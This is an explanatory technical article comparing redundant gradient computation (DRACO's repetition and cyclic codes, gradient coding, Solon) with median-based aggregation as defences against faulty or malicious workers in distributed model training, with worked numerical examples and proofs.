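# Redundant gradient computation as a defence for distributed training, compared with median and trimmed-mean aggregation

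## Distributed training with workers that cannot be trusted

Distributed training splits the work of training one machine-learning model across many computers. Large models depend on it because a single machine would take far too long. But the finished model depends on numbers from every machine, and some of them may be wrong because a chip is defective, a program has a bug, or whoever runs the machine wants to sabotage the training. There are two main defences. One gives the same piece of work to several machines and compares their answers, which requires extra computation. The other assigns each piece once and combines the answers with a statistic, such as the median, that a few bad values cannot move far. This avoids the extra computation but only approximates the right answer.

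### One training step

A model is treated here as a long list of d numbers called parameters. A loss function measures with a single number how badly the model does on example data. The gradient is a list of the rates at which the loss rises as each parameter grows, so it also has d entries. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every parameter a little in the direction opposite to its entry in the gradient.

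Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would be slow, so training draws a new mini-batch, a random sample of B examples, for each step. The gradient on a mini-batch is right on average but noisy.

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, describe the usual way to spread this over many machines. One machine, the server (often "parameter server"), holds the model. P other machines, the workers, compute gradients for it. A step goes like this:

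1. The server draws a mini-batch of B examples and splits it into P parts.
2. It sends each worker the current parameters and one part of the mini-batch.
3. Each worker computes the gradient on its part and sends the result back.
4. The server averages the P results.
5. It multiplies the average by the learning rate, a small positive number, and subtracts the product from the parameters.

Suppose six workers train a model with one parameter, so each gradient is a single number. The six true gradients are 2, 3, 7, 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 18 and average 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the server lowers the parameter by 0.3. Worker 3's gradient of 7 is correct, even though it is much larger than the others, because that worker's part of the mini-batch happened to contain examples with larger gradients.

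### How one worker ruins an average

Now suppose worker 1 sends −900 instead of 2. The other five workers still send correct gradients, but these add up to only 16, so the sum becomes −884 and the average about −147. The server raises the parameter by 14.7 when it should have lowered it by 0.3.

One might hope to fix this by giving some workers less weight than others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no choice of weights helps, and the proof takes one line. Take any rule that multiplies each worker's answer V by a fixed non-zero weight λ and adds up the results:

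F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λ₆V₆

Suppose worker 1 wants the outcome to be U, where U can be anything at all. It sends

V₁ = (U − λ₂V₂ − … − λ₆V₆) / λ₁

and F comes out as exactly U. A smaller weight on worker 1 only means that worker 1 has to send a bigger number. A weight of zero would work, but then the server has to know already which worker to ignore.

In the example, every weight is 1/6 and the other five gradients add up to 16. To make the average −3, worker 1 sends 6 × (−3) − 16 = −34, which is much less conspicuous than −900. The parameter then rises exactly as fast as it should have fallen. Setting the average exactly requires knowing what the other workers will send. Without that knowledge, a worker can still move the average any distance, but less precisely.

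### Faults and strangers

Faulty hardware is one reason a worker may return wrong gradients. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines silent data corruption as faulty hardware producing a wrong result without raising any error. The program treats the wrong value as valid, and the value can pass into the gradients and then the parameters while the loss still looks normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta, which attributed six unplanned interruptions to such corruption during 54 days of training a Llama 3 model, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

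Ma and colleagues also measured the damage by pairing each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's health tests with a healthy machine and running the same training on both. Most of the errors were small, and even at the worst step on the worst machine, the error in the gradient was about 5% of the size of the true gradient. But the damage could still add up, and models on faulty machines drifted towards different parameters. During fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), some machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases wrecked the model.

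A faulty chip doesn't typically send −900, but it could. Computers often store gradients in a 16-bit format in which a few bits, the exponent, set the scale of the number. Xia and colleagues report that flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), which is 256 for j = 3 and about four billion for j = 5.

Some training runs are open to strangers, so nobody can vouch for every machine in them. *Agora* (2026) describes *Pluralis-8B*, an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained for 40 days on the machines of 330 contributors, most of whom used consumer graphics cards. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model from another open run. In that run, a validator scores the participants' updates and selects which ones to use, and the system rescales updates relative to their median size so that no single participant can dominate.

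The training step above assumes data-parallel training, in which every worker has the whole model and a different share of the data, but not all of these runs work that way. Agora splits the model between machines, which pass intermediate results to each other. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that earlier work on untrustworthy workers assumes data-parallel training, and that the traffic between parts of a split model needs its own checks. The defences compared here are for data-parallel training.

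### What a corrupt worker may do

Researchers mostly cover every kind of failure with one worst-case assumption, that a corrupt worker may return anything, by accident or on purpose. The number of corrupt workers is s. Researchers call such workers "Byzantine", after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared faulty computer components to traitors among a group of generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger.

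The usual threat model has an honest server and at most s corrupt workers out of P. The server also holds the data, an assumption that Rajput and colleagues state explicitly. It can therefore give the same examples to two workers, which it could not do if each worker's examples were private. This arrangement also avoids biased local data, which the conference paper *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists among the causes of failure.

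The model otherwise assumes a powerful attacker. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, grant the corrupt workers unlimited computing power, the entire data set, and knowledge of the training algorithm and any defence in place. Blanchard and colleagues also let them see what the other workers send. In their setup, a worker gains little by sending nothing, because the server substitutes a zero and continues.

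The corrupt workers may also collude, which can break rules that withstand a single corrupt worker. Suppose that instead of averaging, the server picks the received value with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If only worker 1 is corrupt and sends −900, the server picks 1, which is an honest value. If worker 2 is also corrupt, it can send −177.4, which is the average of all six values, including its own. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks −177.4. Blanchard and colleagues use this argument to rule out the method whenever there are two or more corrupt workers.

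Papers differ on how the attacker chooses which workers to corrupt. In *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020), the attacker, which the literature calls "omniscient", knows which worker computes what and can corrupt a new set of workers at every step. Rajput and colleagues keep the corrupt set fixed and have the server assign workers to groups at random. A defence can do well in one of these settings and badly in the other.

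Trusting the server is also an assumption. Blanchard and colleagues note that replicating the server with standard techniques could remove this single point of failure, but like most of the field, they assume the server is reliable.

Papers on this subject also describe training setups as "adversarial". In most of machine learning, adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. Here, the adversaries are some of the workers, who send incorrect gradients but leave the inputs unchanged.

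### Two defences

The first defence is redundancy, in which the server gives the same gradient computation to several workers. Honest workers with the same parameters and the same examples should return the same answer, so a wrong answer will differ from the honest ones. If workers 2 and 3 also compute worker 1's gradient, the server receives −900, 2 and 2, and has good reason to keep the 2. The aim is exact recovery, where the server ends up with the same gradient sum as if no worker were corrupt. DRACO is the standard example. The redundancy ratio r is the average number of workers that compute each gradient, so r = 1 means no redundancy. At the other extreme, every worker computes every gradient, and Blanchard and colleagues objected that this much computation would defeat the purpose of distributing the work. The schemes of interest use a ratio between these extremes.

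The second defence is statistical aggregation, also called robust aggregation. Only one worker computes each gradient, and the server replaces the average with something like a median or a trimmed mean. This adds no work for the workers, but the server has no copies to compare, so it can't check whether a gradient is correct. It can only check whether a gradient is unusual compared with the others. The method therefore relies on honest gradients being roughly alike, and worker 3's honest gradient of 7 shows that they need not be.

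The papers use different letters for the same things. P, s, r, B and d are the letters of Chen and colleagues, and these are the equivalents elsewhere:

| Quantity | Letter | Blanchard and colleagues | Rajput and colleagues | Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | P | n | p | K |
| Corrupt workers | s | f | q | q |
| Redundancy ratio | r | none | r | r |
| Batch size | B | none | b | b |
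| Parameters | d | d | d | d |

### From majority votes to missing answers

Repeating a computation to catch errors is a much older idea than machine learning. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. His basic idea was to give several identical machines the same input and accept the majority result. If each of three machines is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For example, if each machine is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

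Two of his caveats also apply to distributed training. First, a system can't be more reliable than the part that produces its final output. In distributed training that part is the server, which is one reason the threat model assumes the server is honest. Second, he assumed that parts fail independently, which he admitted was a simplification. The assumption still works reasonably well for hardware faults. Xia and colleagues, for example, run one sensitive part of the computation twice and treat any mismatch as an error, because a passing fault should not affect both runs in the same way. The assumption fails completely when workers collude. If two of three copies come from corrupt workers who send the same wrong number, that number is certain to win the vote. Defences against corrupt workers therefore start from the number of corrupt workers, s, rather than a failure rate.

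A more direct ancestor dealt with workers that are merely slow. On cheap rented machines at Amazon, Tandon, Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Coding*, found some that took up to five times as long as usual to deliver their gradients, and a server that waits for everyone waits for the slowest. Their remedy gives each worker more than one gradient to compute and has it send a single weighted sum. (In their notation s counts slow workers, and d counts data samples.)

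Their smallest example has three workers and three gradients, g₁, g₂ and g₃. If these are the first three gradients from above, 2, 3 and 7, their sum is 12.

- Worker 1 computes g₁ and g₂ and sends g₁/2 + g₂ = 4.
- Worker 2 computes g₂ and g₃ and sends g₂ − g₃ = −4.
- Worker 3 computes g₁ and g₃ and sends g₁/2 + g₃ = 8.

Any two of these messages are enough. From workers 1 and 2 the server computes 2 × 4 − (−4) = 12. From workers 1 and 3 it gets 4 + 8 = 12, and from workers 2 and 3 it gets −4 + 2 × 8 = 12. The server can go ahead without whichever worker is late, and no worker needs to know in advance which one that will be. Tandon and colleagues proved that tolerating any s slow workers in this way requires s + 1 copies of each piece of data. With only s copies, every worker holding a particular piece might be slow.

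Now suppose that all three workers answer on time, but worker 3 sends 20 instead of 8. The three pairs give 12, 24 and 36. The server can detect an error, since honest messages would have given the same sum three times, but it can't determine which sum is correct. Each sum would be correct if the worker outside that pair were the corrupt one, and the messages don't show which worker that is. If an answer were missing instead, the server could identify the worker responsible and work around it. Chen and colleagues name the need to find out who sent the wrong answer as the reason why corrupt workers are often harder to deal with than slow ones.

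The same gap appears when workers simply repeat the same computation. The server needs s + 1 copies to tolerate s missing answers, because one surviving copy is enough. It needs 2s + 1 copies to tolerate s wrong answers that all agree with each other, because s + 1 honest copies must outvote them.

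## Exact recovery by repeated computation and majority vote

A vote among 2s + 1 copies settles a single gradient. A training step needs many gradients, so a full scheme must also fix which workers compute which ones and how the server puts the results together. Chen and colleagues describe DRACO, and any scheme like it, by three choices:

- The assignment, A, fixes which worker computes which gradients.
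- The encoding, E, fixes how each worker combines its gradients into the one vector that it sends.
- The decoding, D, fixes how the server turns the P vectors it receives into an update.

The assignment is a table with a row for each worker and a column for each gradient. An entry is 1 if that worker computes that gradient and 0 otherwise. To keep the counting simple, Chen and colleagues assume as many gradients as workers (B = P), as in the six-worker example.

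Ordinary training is the case in which worker j computes only gradient j and sends it unchanged, and the server takes the average. Statistical aggregation changes only the decoding, for example by replacing the average with the geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to all the workers' vectors. DRACO changes which gradients each worker computes, what it sends, and how the server decodes the results.

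### Redundancy and tolerance

The redundancy ratio is the number of ones in the assignment table divided by the number of workers:

r = (number of ones in A) / P

Because B = P, this average number of gradients per worker is also the average number of workers per gradient.

To define tolerance, let g₁, …, g_P be the true gradients and let zⱼ be the vector that worker j ought to send. What worker j actually sends is zⱼ + nⱼ, where nⱼ is zero for an honest worker and can be anything for a corrupt one. A scheme tolerates s corrupt workers if

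D(z₁ + n₁, …, z_P + n_P) = g₁ + … + g_P

whenever at most s of the errors nⱼ differ from zero. This has to hold for every choice of s workers, every error they might add and every set of true gradients, and not just with high probability. It is a condition on a single step, so the corrupt workers may also change from one step to the next.

### The repetition code

DRACO's simpler design is the repetition code, which Chen and colleagues adapted from the work of Tandon and colleagues on slow workers. It sets r = 2s + 1 and works as follows:

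1. The server divides the workers into P/r groups of r workers each, and divides the gradients into P/r sets of r gradients each.
2. Every worker in a group computes all r gradients in that group's set and sends their sum.
3. For each group, the server keeps the vector that more than half of the workers sent.
4. The server adds up the winning vectors.

(The DRACO paper's text describes r groups, but its assignment table has P/r groups of size r, which is what the vote needs. The wording may come from Tandon and colleagues, who use "group" for a set of workers that together hold one full copy of the data.)

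With s = 1, the six workers from the earlier example form two groups of three. Workers 1, 2 and 3 each compute the gradients 2, 3 and 7, and workers 4, 5 and 6 each compute 1, 2 and 3. Worker 1 again sends −900.

| Group | Correct sum | The server receives | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers 1, 2, 3 | 12 | −900, 12, 12 | 12 |
| Workers 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

The winning gradients add up to 18, so the mean is 3 and the parameter falls by 0.3, exactly as it would have without the attack. The unusually large gradient of 7 counts in full because the server checks only whether copies agree.

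Each worker now computes three gradients instead of one, for a total of 18 instead of 6. Without redundancy, the same amount of computation could have covered a mini-batch three times as large. Chen and colleagues admit on their conference poster that the redundancy "seems wasteful". But the traffic doesn't grow, because each worker still sends one vector of d numbers.

### Counting the votes

In the example each vote is a single number, but in practice it is a vector that may have millions of entries, so comparisons take a lot of computation. Comparing every pair of vectors in a group takes r(r − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 55 for r = 11 and 5,050 for r = 101.

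Chen and colleagues use a faster method that Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore invented in 1980, as Moore recalls on his web page *A Linear Time Majority Vote Algorithm*. The original motivation was similar: Moore, in *A Fast Majority Vote Algorithm*, had in mind critical hardware that repeats computations and votes on the results. The server stores one candidate and a counter K, which starts at 0, and goes through the votes one at a time:

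- If K is 0, the server makes the current vote the candidate and sets K to 1.
- If K is above 0 and the vote equals the candidate, the server raises K by 1.
- If K is above 0 and the vote differs from the candidate, the server lowers K by 1.

For the votes −900, 12, 12, the server first stores −900 as the candidate with K = 1. The first 12 differs, so K drops to 0. The server then stores the second 12, the correct answer, as the new candidate.

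The method works because each time K drops, the current vote cancels an earlier one that disagrees with it. After n votes, K copies of the candidate remain and the other n − K votes have cancelled in pairs. Any other value can have at most one vote in each pair, so it has at most (n − K)/2 votes, which is never more than half of n. Any value with a majority must therefore be the candidate.

This takes at most n comparisons. Moore adds a second pass that counts the candidate's votes, in case no value has a majority. With at most s corrupt workers, the honest workers in each group always form a majority, so the server can skip this pass. The server's total work is then proportional to P × d, as it is for a plain average. The method requires honest copies to be exactly equal.

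### Two corrupt workers in one group

Suppose worker 2 is also corrupt, and workers 1 and 2 both send −24. The server receives −24, −24 and 12 from the first group and picks −24. Adding the 6 from the second group gives −18, so the average is −3, and the parameter rises by 0.3 instead of falling by 0.3. The two workers could have produced any other average by agreeing on a different value. Once corrupt workers have a majority in one group, they control the whole sum, even if every other group returns the correct answer.

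If the two workers don't coordinate, and one sends −900 while the other sends −24, no value has a majority. The result of a single pass then depends on the order of the votes. The final candidate is 12 if the order is −900, −24, 12, but −24 if the order is 12, −900, −24. The second pass would reveal that there is no majority. Rajput and colleagues, who also use group votes, set a group's result to zero when there is no majority.

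Two corrupt workers do no harm if they are in different groups. If workers 1 and 4 are corrupt, each is outvoted by the two honest workers in its group. Nine of the 15 possible pairs are split this way. But to count as tolerating two corrupt workers, a scheme must give the correct result for every pair, so this scheme counts as tolerating only one.

Relying on chance to spread corrupt workers across groups gets riskier as more workers are corrupt. Fifteen workers in five groups of three can withstand five corrupt workers only if each group contains exactly one. If the five are chosen at random, this happens about 8% of the time (243 of 3,003 possible choices). An adversary who knows the groups can win a vote with just two workers. In general, as Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy point out, it takes (r + 1)/2 corrupt workers to win the vote in a group of r, so such an adversary will concentrate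 its workers in as few groups as possible.

DRACO's guarantee covers any s corrupt workers, including those an informed adversary would choose. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy also write that DRACO considers only adversaries who attack a random set of workers, but that is true only of the experiments, where Chen and colleagues picked the corrupt workers at random at every step.

### Why 2s copies are not enough

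Chen and colleagues proved that any scheme that tolerates s corrupt workers must have r ≥ 2s + 1, whatever its assignment, encoding and decoding, so no encoding can work with fewer copies.

Suppose only 2s workers compute some gradient, and split them into two groups, X and Y, of s workers each. Keep all other gradients fixed, and let u and v be two possible true values for this one.

- If the true value is u, let the workers in X be corrupt and send exactly what they would have sent if it were v.
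- If the true value is v, let the workers in Y be corrupt and send exactly what they would have sent if it were u.

In both cases, the server receives messages that fit v from X and messages that fit u from Y. All the other workers send the same messages in both cases, because they never computed this gradient. The server must therefore return the same answer in both cases, but the correct sums differ by u − v, so the answer is wrong in at least one of them.

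Here is the argument for s = 2, with four workers computing a sum that may be 12 or 20:

| Worker | Sends | If the true sum is 12 | If the true sum is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | corrupt | honest |
| 2 | 20 | corrupt | honest |
| 3 | 12 | honest | corrupt |
| 4 | 12 | honest | corrupt |

Encoding can't break the tie, because corrupt workers can apply the same encoding to a false gradient. Guessing at random doesn't help either, since any guessing rule will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. With fewer than 2s copies the same argument works with smaller halves. It also applies to each gradient separately, so the server can't save work by giving some gradients many copies and others few. (The proof in the paper's appendix has a small indexing slip that puts one worker in both halves. Starting the second half one worker later fixes it.)

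The repetition code uses 2s + 1 copies of each gradient, the minimum for any scheme of this kind. At most P workers can compute a gradient, so 2s + 1 can't exceed P. Any such scheme can therefore tolerate at most (P − 1)/2 corrupt workers, which means exact recovery needs an honest majority.

The proof depends on two features of the setting. First, the server computes no gradients itself. If it could, it would identify the correct sum in the table above by computing it once. Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, show that s + 1 copies are enough when the server does a little of the gradient computation. Without it, s + 1 copies can leave the server unable to determine the correct sum. For three copies and two corrupt workers, they give a set of reports that fits three different sums, one for each worker who might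 be the honest one.

Second, DRACO makes no assumption about which gradients are plausible, so it needs 2s + 1 copies. If it assumed, as statistical aggregation does, that honest gradients are roughly alike, the server could reject −900 after receiving far fewer.

### What exact recovery buys

If the server obtains the correct sum at every step, then every update and the final model are the same as in a run without corrupt workers that uses the same mini-batches. Any proof that the attack-free algorithm converges, or settles towards a solution, therefore still holds. The proof may have its own conditions, but exact recovery adds no assumption about the loss function or the data, so Chen and colleagues call the guarantee "problem-independent".

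The DRACO paper contrasts exact recovery with median-based methods, whose convergence proofs often require a convex loss, one shaped roughly like a single bowl. Neural network losses generally aren't convex. The median-based proofs also have to be redone for each training algorithm, whereas DRACO works with any algorithm that needs only the sum of the gradients.

Hofmeister and colleagues argue that momentum, where each update includes part of the previous one, is in general incompatible with methods that recover the gradient only approximately. That is a sweeping claim, but exact recovery avoids the problem because the algorithm receives the same gradients as it would without an attack. They also note that approximate recovery can slow training and may do badly when the workers hold different kinds of data.

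Exact recovery guarantees only the correct gradient for the examples the server handed out. If some of those examples have wrong labels, the honest workers assigned to them will return the same gradient, computed with the wrong labels, and the majority vote will select it.

Training may not need exact recovery. Mini-batch gradients are already noisy, and exact recovery reproduces that noise. Chen and colleagues concede that slightly inexact updates often make no noticeable difference to the model, and they suggest approximate recovery as a way to reduce the computation required. The case for exact recovery therefore rests mainly on its worst-case guarantee, and it is strongest where an attacker could exploit even a small error.

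### How the redundancy grows with the number of workers

The required redundancy depends on the number of corrupt workers, so a larger cluster with the same proportion of corrupt workers needs more copies of every gradient. If 10% are corrupt, then s = 0.1P and r = 0.2P + 1:

| Workers (P) | Corrupt workers (s) | Redundancy ratio (r) | Share of the mini-batch per worker, without redundancy | Share per worker at ratio r |
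|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 5 | 11 | 2% | 22% |
| 500 | 50 | 101 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The last column shows why this is a serious problem. Each worker has to process a share r/P of the mini-batch, and with 10% of workers corrupt, that share never falls below 20%, however many workers join. Even ignoring communication time, 500 workers would compute the gradients only about five times as fast as one machine. Rajput and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive when many workers are corrupt. In the extreme case, where almost half the workers are corrupt, r equals P and every worker computes the whole mini-batch.

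The method scales much better if the number of corrupt workers stays fixed as the cluster grows. With s = 5, r is always 11, and each worker's share falls from 22% with 50 workers to 2.2% with 500. Chen and colleagues have this case in mind and consider it realistic, though they acknowledge that median-based methods may tolerate far more corrupt workers.

Whether this assumption is realistic depends on where the corruption comes from. It might hold for a few compromised machines in a private data centre, but in a run open to strangers, the number of corrupt workers could easily grow with the number of participants. A larger cluster will also have more faulty machines, but they may be rare enough that this matters little. If one machine in a thousand is faulty, a cluster of 500 will seldom contain more than two, and r = 5 is enough for two.

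The repetition code also requires 2s + 1 to divide P, but 11 doesn't divide 50 and 101 doesn't divide 500. With 50 workers, the server could form four groups of 11 and either leave the other six workers idle or add them to existing groups, since an extra worker doesn't weaken a group's vote. With 10% of workers corrupt, there can never be more than four groups, because five groups of 0.2P + 1 workers would need P + 5 workers. Each worker therefore has to process at least a quarter of the mini-batch. DRACO's other design, the cyclic code, achieves the same redundancy ratio without requiring 2s + 1 to divide P.

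## Exact recovery from coded combinations of gradients

In Tandon and colleagues' example with three workers, one wrong message left the server with three different sums and no way to choose between them. Adding a fourth worker and a third copy of each gradient solves the problem. In Chen and colleagues' example, four workers each compute three of four gradients and send a weighted sum, and any two messages are enough to calculate the total. If one worker is corrupt, the three pairs of honest workers all give the same total. The pairs that include the corrupt worker give totals that differ from it and from each other.

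The server could try every combination of workers like this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 45 workers and s = 5, it would have to compare groups of 35, and there are about 3.2 billion of those. The cyclic code instead uses weights that let the server calculate directly which workers are corrupt.

### Gradients in a circle

The P gradients can be thought of as arranged in a circle. Each worker starts at a different gradient and computes 2s + 1 consecutive ones. Every gradient then has 2s + 1 copies, the minimum for exact recovery.

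Five workers, one of which may be corrupt, compute the first five gradients from the earlier example (2, 3, 7, 1 and 2), which add up to 15. Worker 1 computes gradients 1, 2 and 3, worker 2 computes gradients 2, 3 and 4, and the pattern wraps around, so worker 5 computes gradients 5, 1 and 2.

The weights are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and correspond to points in a plane. Each worker gets one of five evenly spaced points on the circle of radius 1 around zero. Worker 1 gets x₁ = 1, worker 2 gets the point a fifth of a turn further on, ω ≈ 0.31 + 0.95i, and workers 3, 4 and 5 get ω², ω³ and ω⁴. Multiplying points on this circle adds their angles, so ω⁵ = 1, and the five points are the fifth roots of unity.

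Workers 2 and 3 don't compute gradient 1. Its weight in worker j's message is

(xⱼ − x₂)(xⱼ − x₃)

which is zero for exactly those two workers. The other gradients get weights of the same form, each with zeros at the two workers who lack that gradient. When multiplied out, every weight is xⱼ² plus a multiple of xⱼ plus a constant. Worker j's whole message is therefore

zⱼ = S xⱼ² + B xⱼ + A

where S is the sum of all five gradients, and A and B are other mixtures that the server doesn't need. All the correct messages lie on one quadratic curve, and the server wants its leading coefficient. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three correct messages are enough. In general, P − 2s − 1 workers lack each gradient, the curve has that degree, and any P − 2s correct messages determine it.

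Chen and colleagues write the same construction with the inverse Fourier matrix C, whose entry in row m and column j is xⱼ^(m−1)/√P. Its first row holds the points' zeroth powers, its second row their first powers, and so on. If C_L is the first P − 2s rows, the table of weights is

W = [Q 1] C_L

Each row of W corresponds to one gradient and each column to one worker. Q holds the lower coefficients, which put the zeros in the right places, and the column of ones holds the leading coefficients. The example omits the factor 1/√P because it only changes the scale.

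(The DRACO paper has some index slips here. One line makes the weights zero where a worker does have the gradient, when it should be where the worker doesn't. The paper also gives the number of honest columns needed as P − 2s + 1 in one place and P − (2s + 1) in another, but its proof uses the correct number, P − 2s.)

### Finding the corrupt worker

The server checks the messages against the last 2s rows of C, which the weights don't use. In the example these rows hold the third and fourth powers of the points. Any two different rows of C are orthogonal: if one multiplies each entry of one row by the complex conjugate of the matching entry in the other and adds up the products, they cancel, because they are spread evenly around the circle. Correct messages are combinations of the first three rows, so both of these check values are zero:

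H₃ = z₁/x₁³ + … + z₅/x₅³

H₄ = z₁/x₁⁴ + … + z₅/x₅⁴

Now suppose worker 3 sends −900.

| Worker | Computes gradients | Correct message | Server receives | H₄/H₃ if this worker is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 17.07 + 10.63i | 17.07 + 10.63i | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | −20.23 + 19.95i | −20.23 + 19.95i | 0.31 − 0.95i |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | −7.07 − 12.64i | −900 | −0.81 − 0.59i |
| 4 | 4, 5, 1 | 0.85 + 9.51i | 0.85 + 9.51i | −0.81 + 0.59i |
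| 5 | 5, 1, 2 | −7.40 − 8.00i | −7.40 − 8.00i | 0.31 + 0.95i |

Everything except worker 3's error, n, cancels, which leaves H₃ = n/x₃³ and H₄ = n/x₃⁴. The ratio H₄/H₃ is therefore 1/x₃, whatever the size of the error. Here H₃ is about −263.9 + 853.1i and H₄ is about 715.0 − 535.1i, so the ratio is about −0.81 − 0.59i. Only worker 3 has this value in the last column of the table, so worker 3 must be corrupt.

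The server drops worker 3 and finds the leading coefficient from any three of the others. With workers 1, 2 and 5, it calculates

0.724 z₁ + (−0.362 + 0.263i) z₂ + (−0.362 − 0.263i) z₅

and gets 15, apart from rounding.

### Several corrupt workers and long vectors

In real training each message is a vector with d entries, and there may be several corrupt workers. The full procedure is as follows:

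1. The server draws d random numbers, multiplies each message entry by entry with them, and adds up the products. This random projection reduces each message to a single number.
2. From these P numbers it calculates 2s check values, one for each of the last 2s rows of C.
3. It solves s linear equations to find a rule that predicts each check value from the s before it.
4. It uses the rule to fill in the other P − 2s values of the sequence and reverses the Fourier transform. The result is one number per worker, which is non-zero only for corrupt workers.
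5. It drops those workers and calculates the gradient sum from the full vectors of the rest.

The projection works because the server uses the same random numbers for every worker, so correct messages still lie on a curve. An error vanishes in the projection with probability zero. The server has to draw the numbers after the messages arrive, because a corrupt worker who knew them in advance could construct an error that projects to zero.

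The rule in step 3 exists because each corrupt worker adds to the check values a geometric sequence with ratio 1/xⱼ. A sum of s geometric sequences obeys a rule of this kind. The Fibonacci numbers, for example, are a sum of two geometric sequences, and each is the sum of the previous two. With s = 1, the rule is multiplication by the ratio H₄/H₃.

When d is much larger than P, nearly all of the server's work is in steps 1 and 5, and it grows in proportion to P × d, as it does for the majority vote.

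### When zero isn't exactly zero

Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, this procedure finds exactly the corrupt workers with probability 1. On a real computer, rounding leaves small non-zero values even for honest workers, so checking for any non-zero value could flag everyone. The server therefore needs a threshold, which the DRACO paper doesn't specify.

If the threshold is too low, the server may discard messages from honest workers, but it needs only P − 2s correct messages, so it can drop s honest workers along with s corrupt ones and still recover the sum. If the threshold is too high, small errors go undetected and recovery is only approximate. Larger errors can also go undetected if the random projection shrinks them enough, but this is rare. An error a thousand times the size of the threshold goes undetected less than 0.1% of the time.

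The way the server numbers the workers also affects the size of the weights, and large weights increase rounding errors. With 45 workers and s = 5, a setting that Chen and colleagues tested, the largest weight would be about 1.2 million if worker j started at gradient j, as in the small example. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so rounding a message of that size could introduce an error of several per cent of a gradient. In a 16-bit format, the rounding errors would be far larger than the gradients. The formula in the DRACO paper has each worker start where the previous one stopped, which spreads the copies of each gradient around the circle and keeps every weight below 5. The paper doesn't mention this advantage, but anyone implementing the code would want to keep that numbering.

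### Cyclic code or majority vote?

The main advantage of the cyclic code is that it works for any number of workers from 2s + 1 up. With 50 workers and s = 5, each worker processes 22% of the mini-batch, compared with at least 25% under the repetition code.

The cyclic code is more fragile when more than s workers are corrupt. Suppose workers 1 and 2 in the example both use the same false value for gradient 3. Worker 3 is the only other worker that computes this gradient, so its message is the only one off the curve. The server drops worker 3, which is honest, and includes the false gradient in the sum.

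Under the cyclic code, corrupt workers can collude without sharing a gradient. For any three workers, there is a wrong curve that differs from the correct one only at their three points. Two of them can move their messages onto it, which makes the third look corrupt. With six workers and s = 1, any two colluding workers can shift the sum by any amount. Under the repetition code, only the six pairs that share a group, out of 15, can do this. Both codes guarantee recovery from up to s corrupt workers, but a coordinated attack by s + 1 workers defeats the cyclic code, while voting in groups often still recovers the correct sum with more than s corrupt workers.

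Complex numbers also take twice as much space as real ones. To avoid doubling the traffic, Chen and colleagues have workers put the first half of each gradient in the real part and the second half in the imaginary part. The server recovers the full gradient by joining the two halves end to end. Chen and colleagues write that the halves should be added, but that would mix different parameters.

The circular assignment has a use without the Fourier decoder as well, since some later schemes apply statistical aggregation to the coded messages instead.

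### Extra copies for shorter messages

A DRACO worker always sends as much data as a worker in ordinary training. *Solon* (2021) uses redundant gradients to reduce this traffic as well, and describes a trade-off between computation, communication and the number of corrupt workers a scheme can tolerate.

Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali (2021), in *Optimal Communication-Computation Trade-Off in Heterogeneous Gradient Coding*, worked out the exact price for schemes in which workers send linear combinations of gradients. If every gradient has at least r copies and no worker is slow, the shortest possible message has

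d / (r − 2s)

entries. Each slow worker that the server wants to tolerate takes another 1 off the denominator.

The curve from the cyclic code helps to explain the formula. A curve that can correct s errors has P − 2s free coefficients. Each gradient's contribution must be zero at the P − r workers that don't compute it, which uses up P − r of those coefficients and leaves r − 2s. DRACO has r = 2s + 1, so only one coefficient is left, and it encodes the whole sum. When r is larger, the workers can cut the gradient into r − 2s pieces and encode them all in one curve.

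The paper's example has five workers, one of which may be slow, and at least three copies of each gradient. Each worker sends a message of length d/2, where d is the length of the gradient. The messages are points on a cubic curve, so the server can reconstruct the curve from any four of them. The curve's value at 0 is the first half of the gradient sum, and its value at −1 is the second half.

This can be worthwhile when the network is the bottleneck. With s = 5, going from 11 copies of each gradient to 15 raises computation by 36% but cuts each message to a fifth of its length. However, the server still sends out full-length parameters, and the copies have to be spread evenly because the gradient with the fewest copies determines the message length.

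In the *Solon* experiments, the method reached the same accuracy 80% faster than DRACO and over ten times faster than Bulyan, a form of statistical aggregation. Solon still needs at least 2s + 1 copies, but it makes better use of copies beyond that minimum, so it suits clusters with spare computing power and slow connections.

### Mixing the data before the computation

For some simple models, the server can mix the data before the workers compute anything, which protects the computation with much less work than 2s + 1 copies require.

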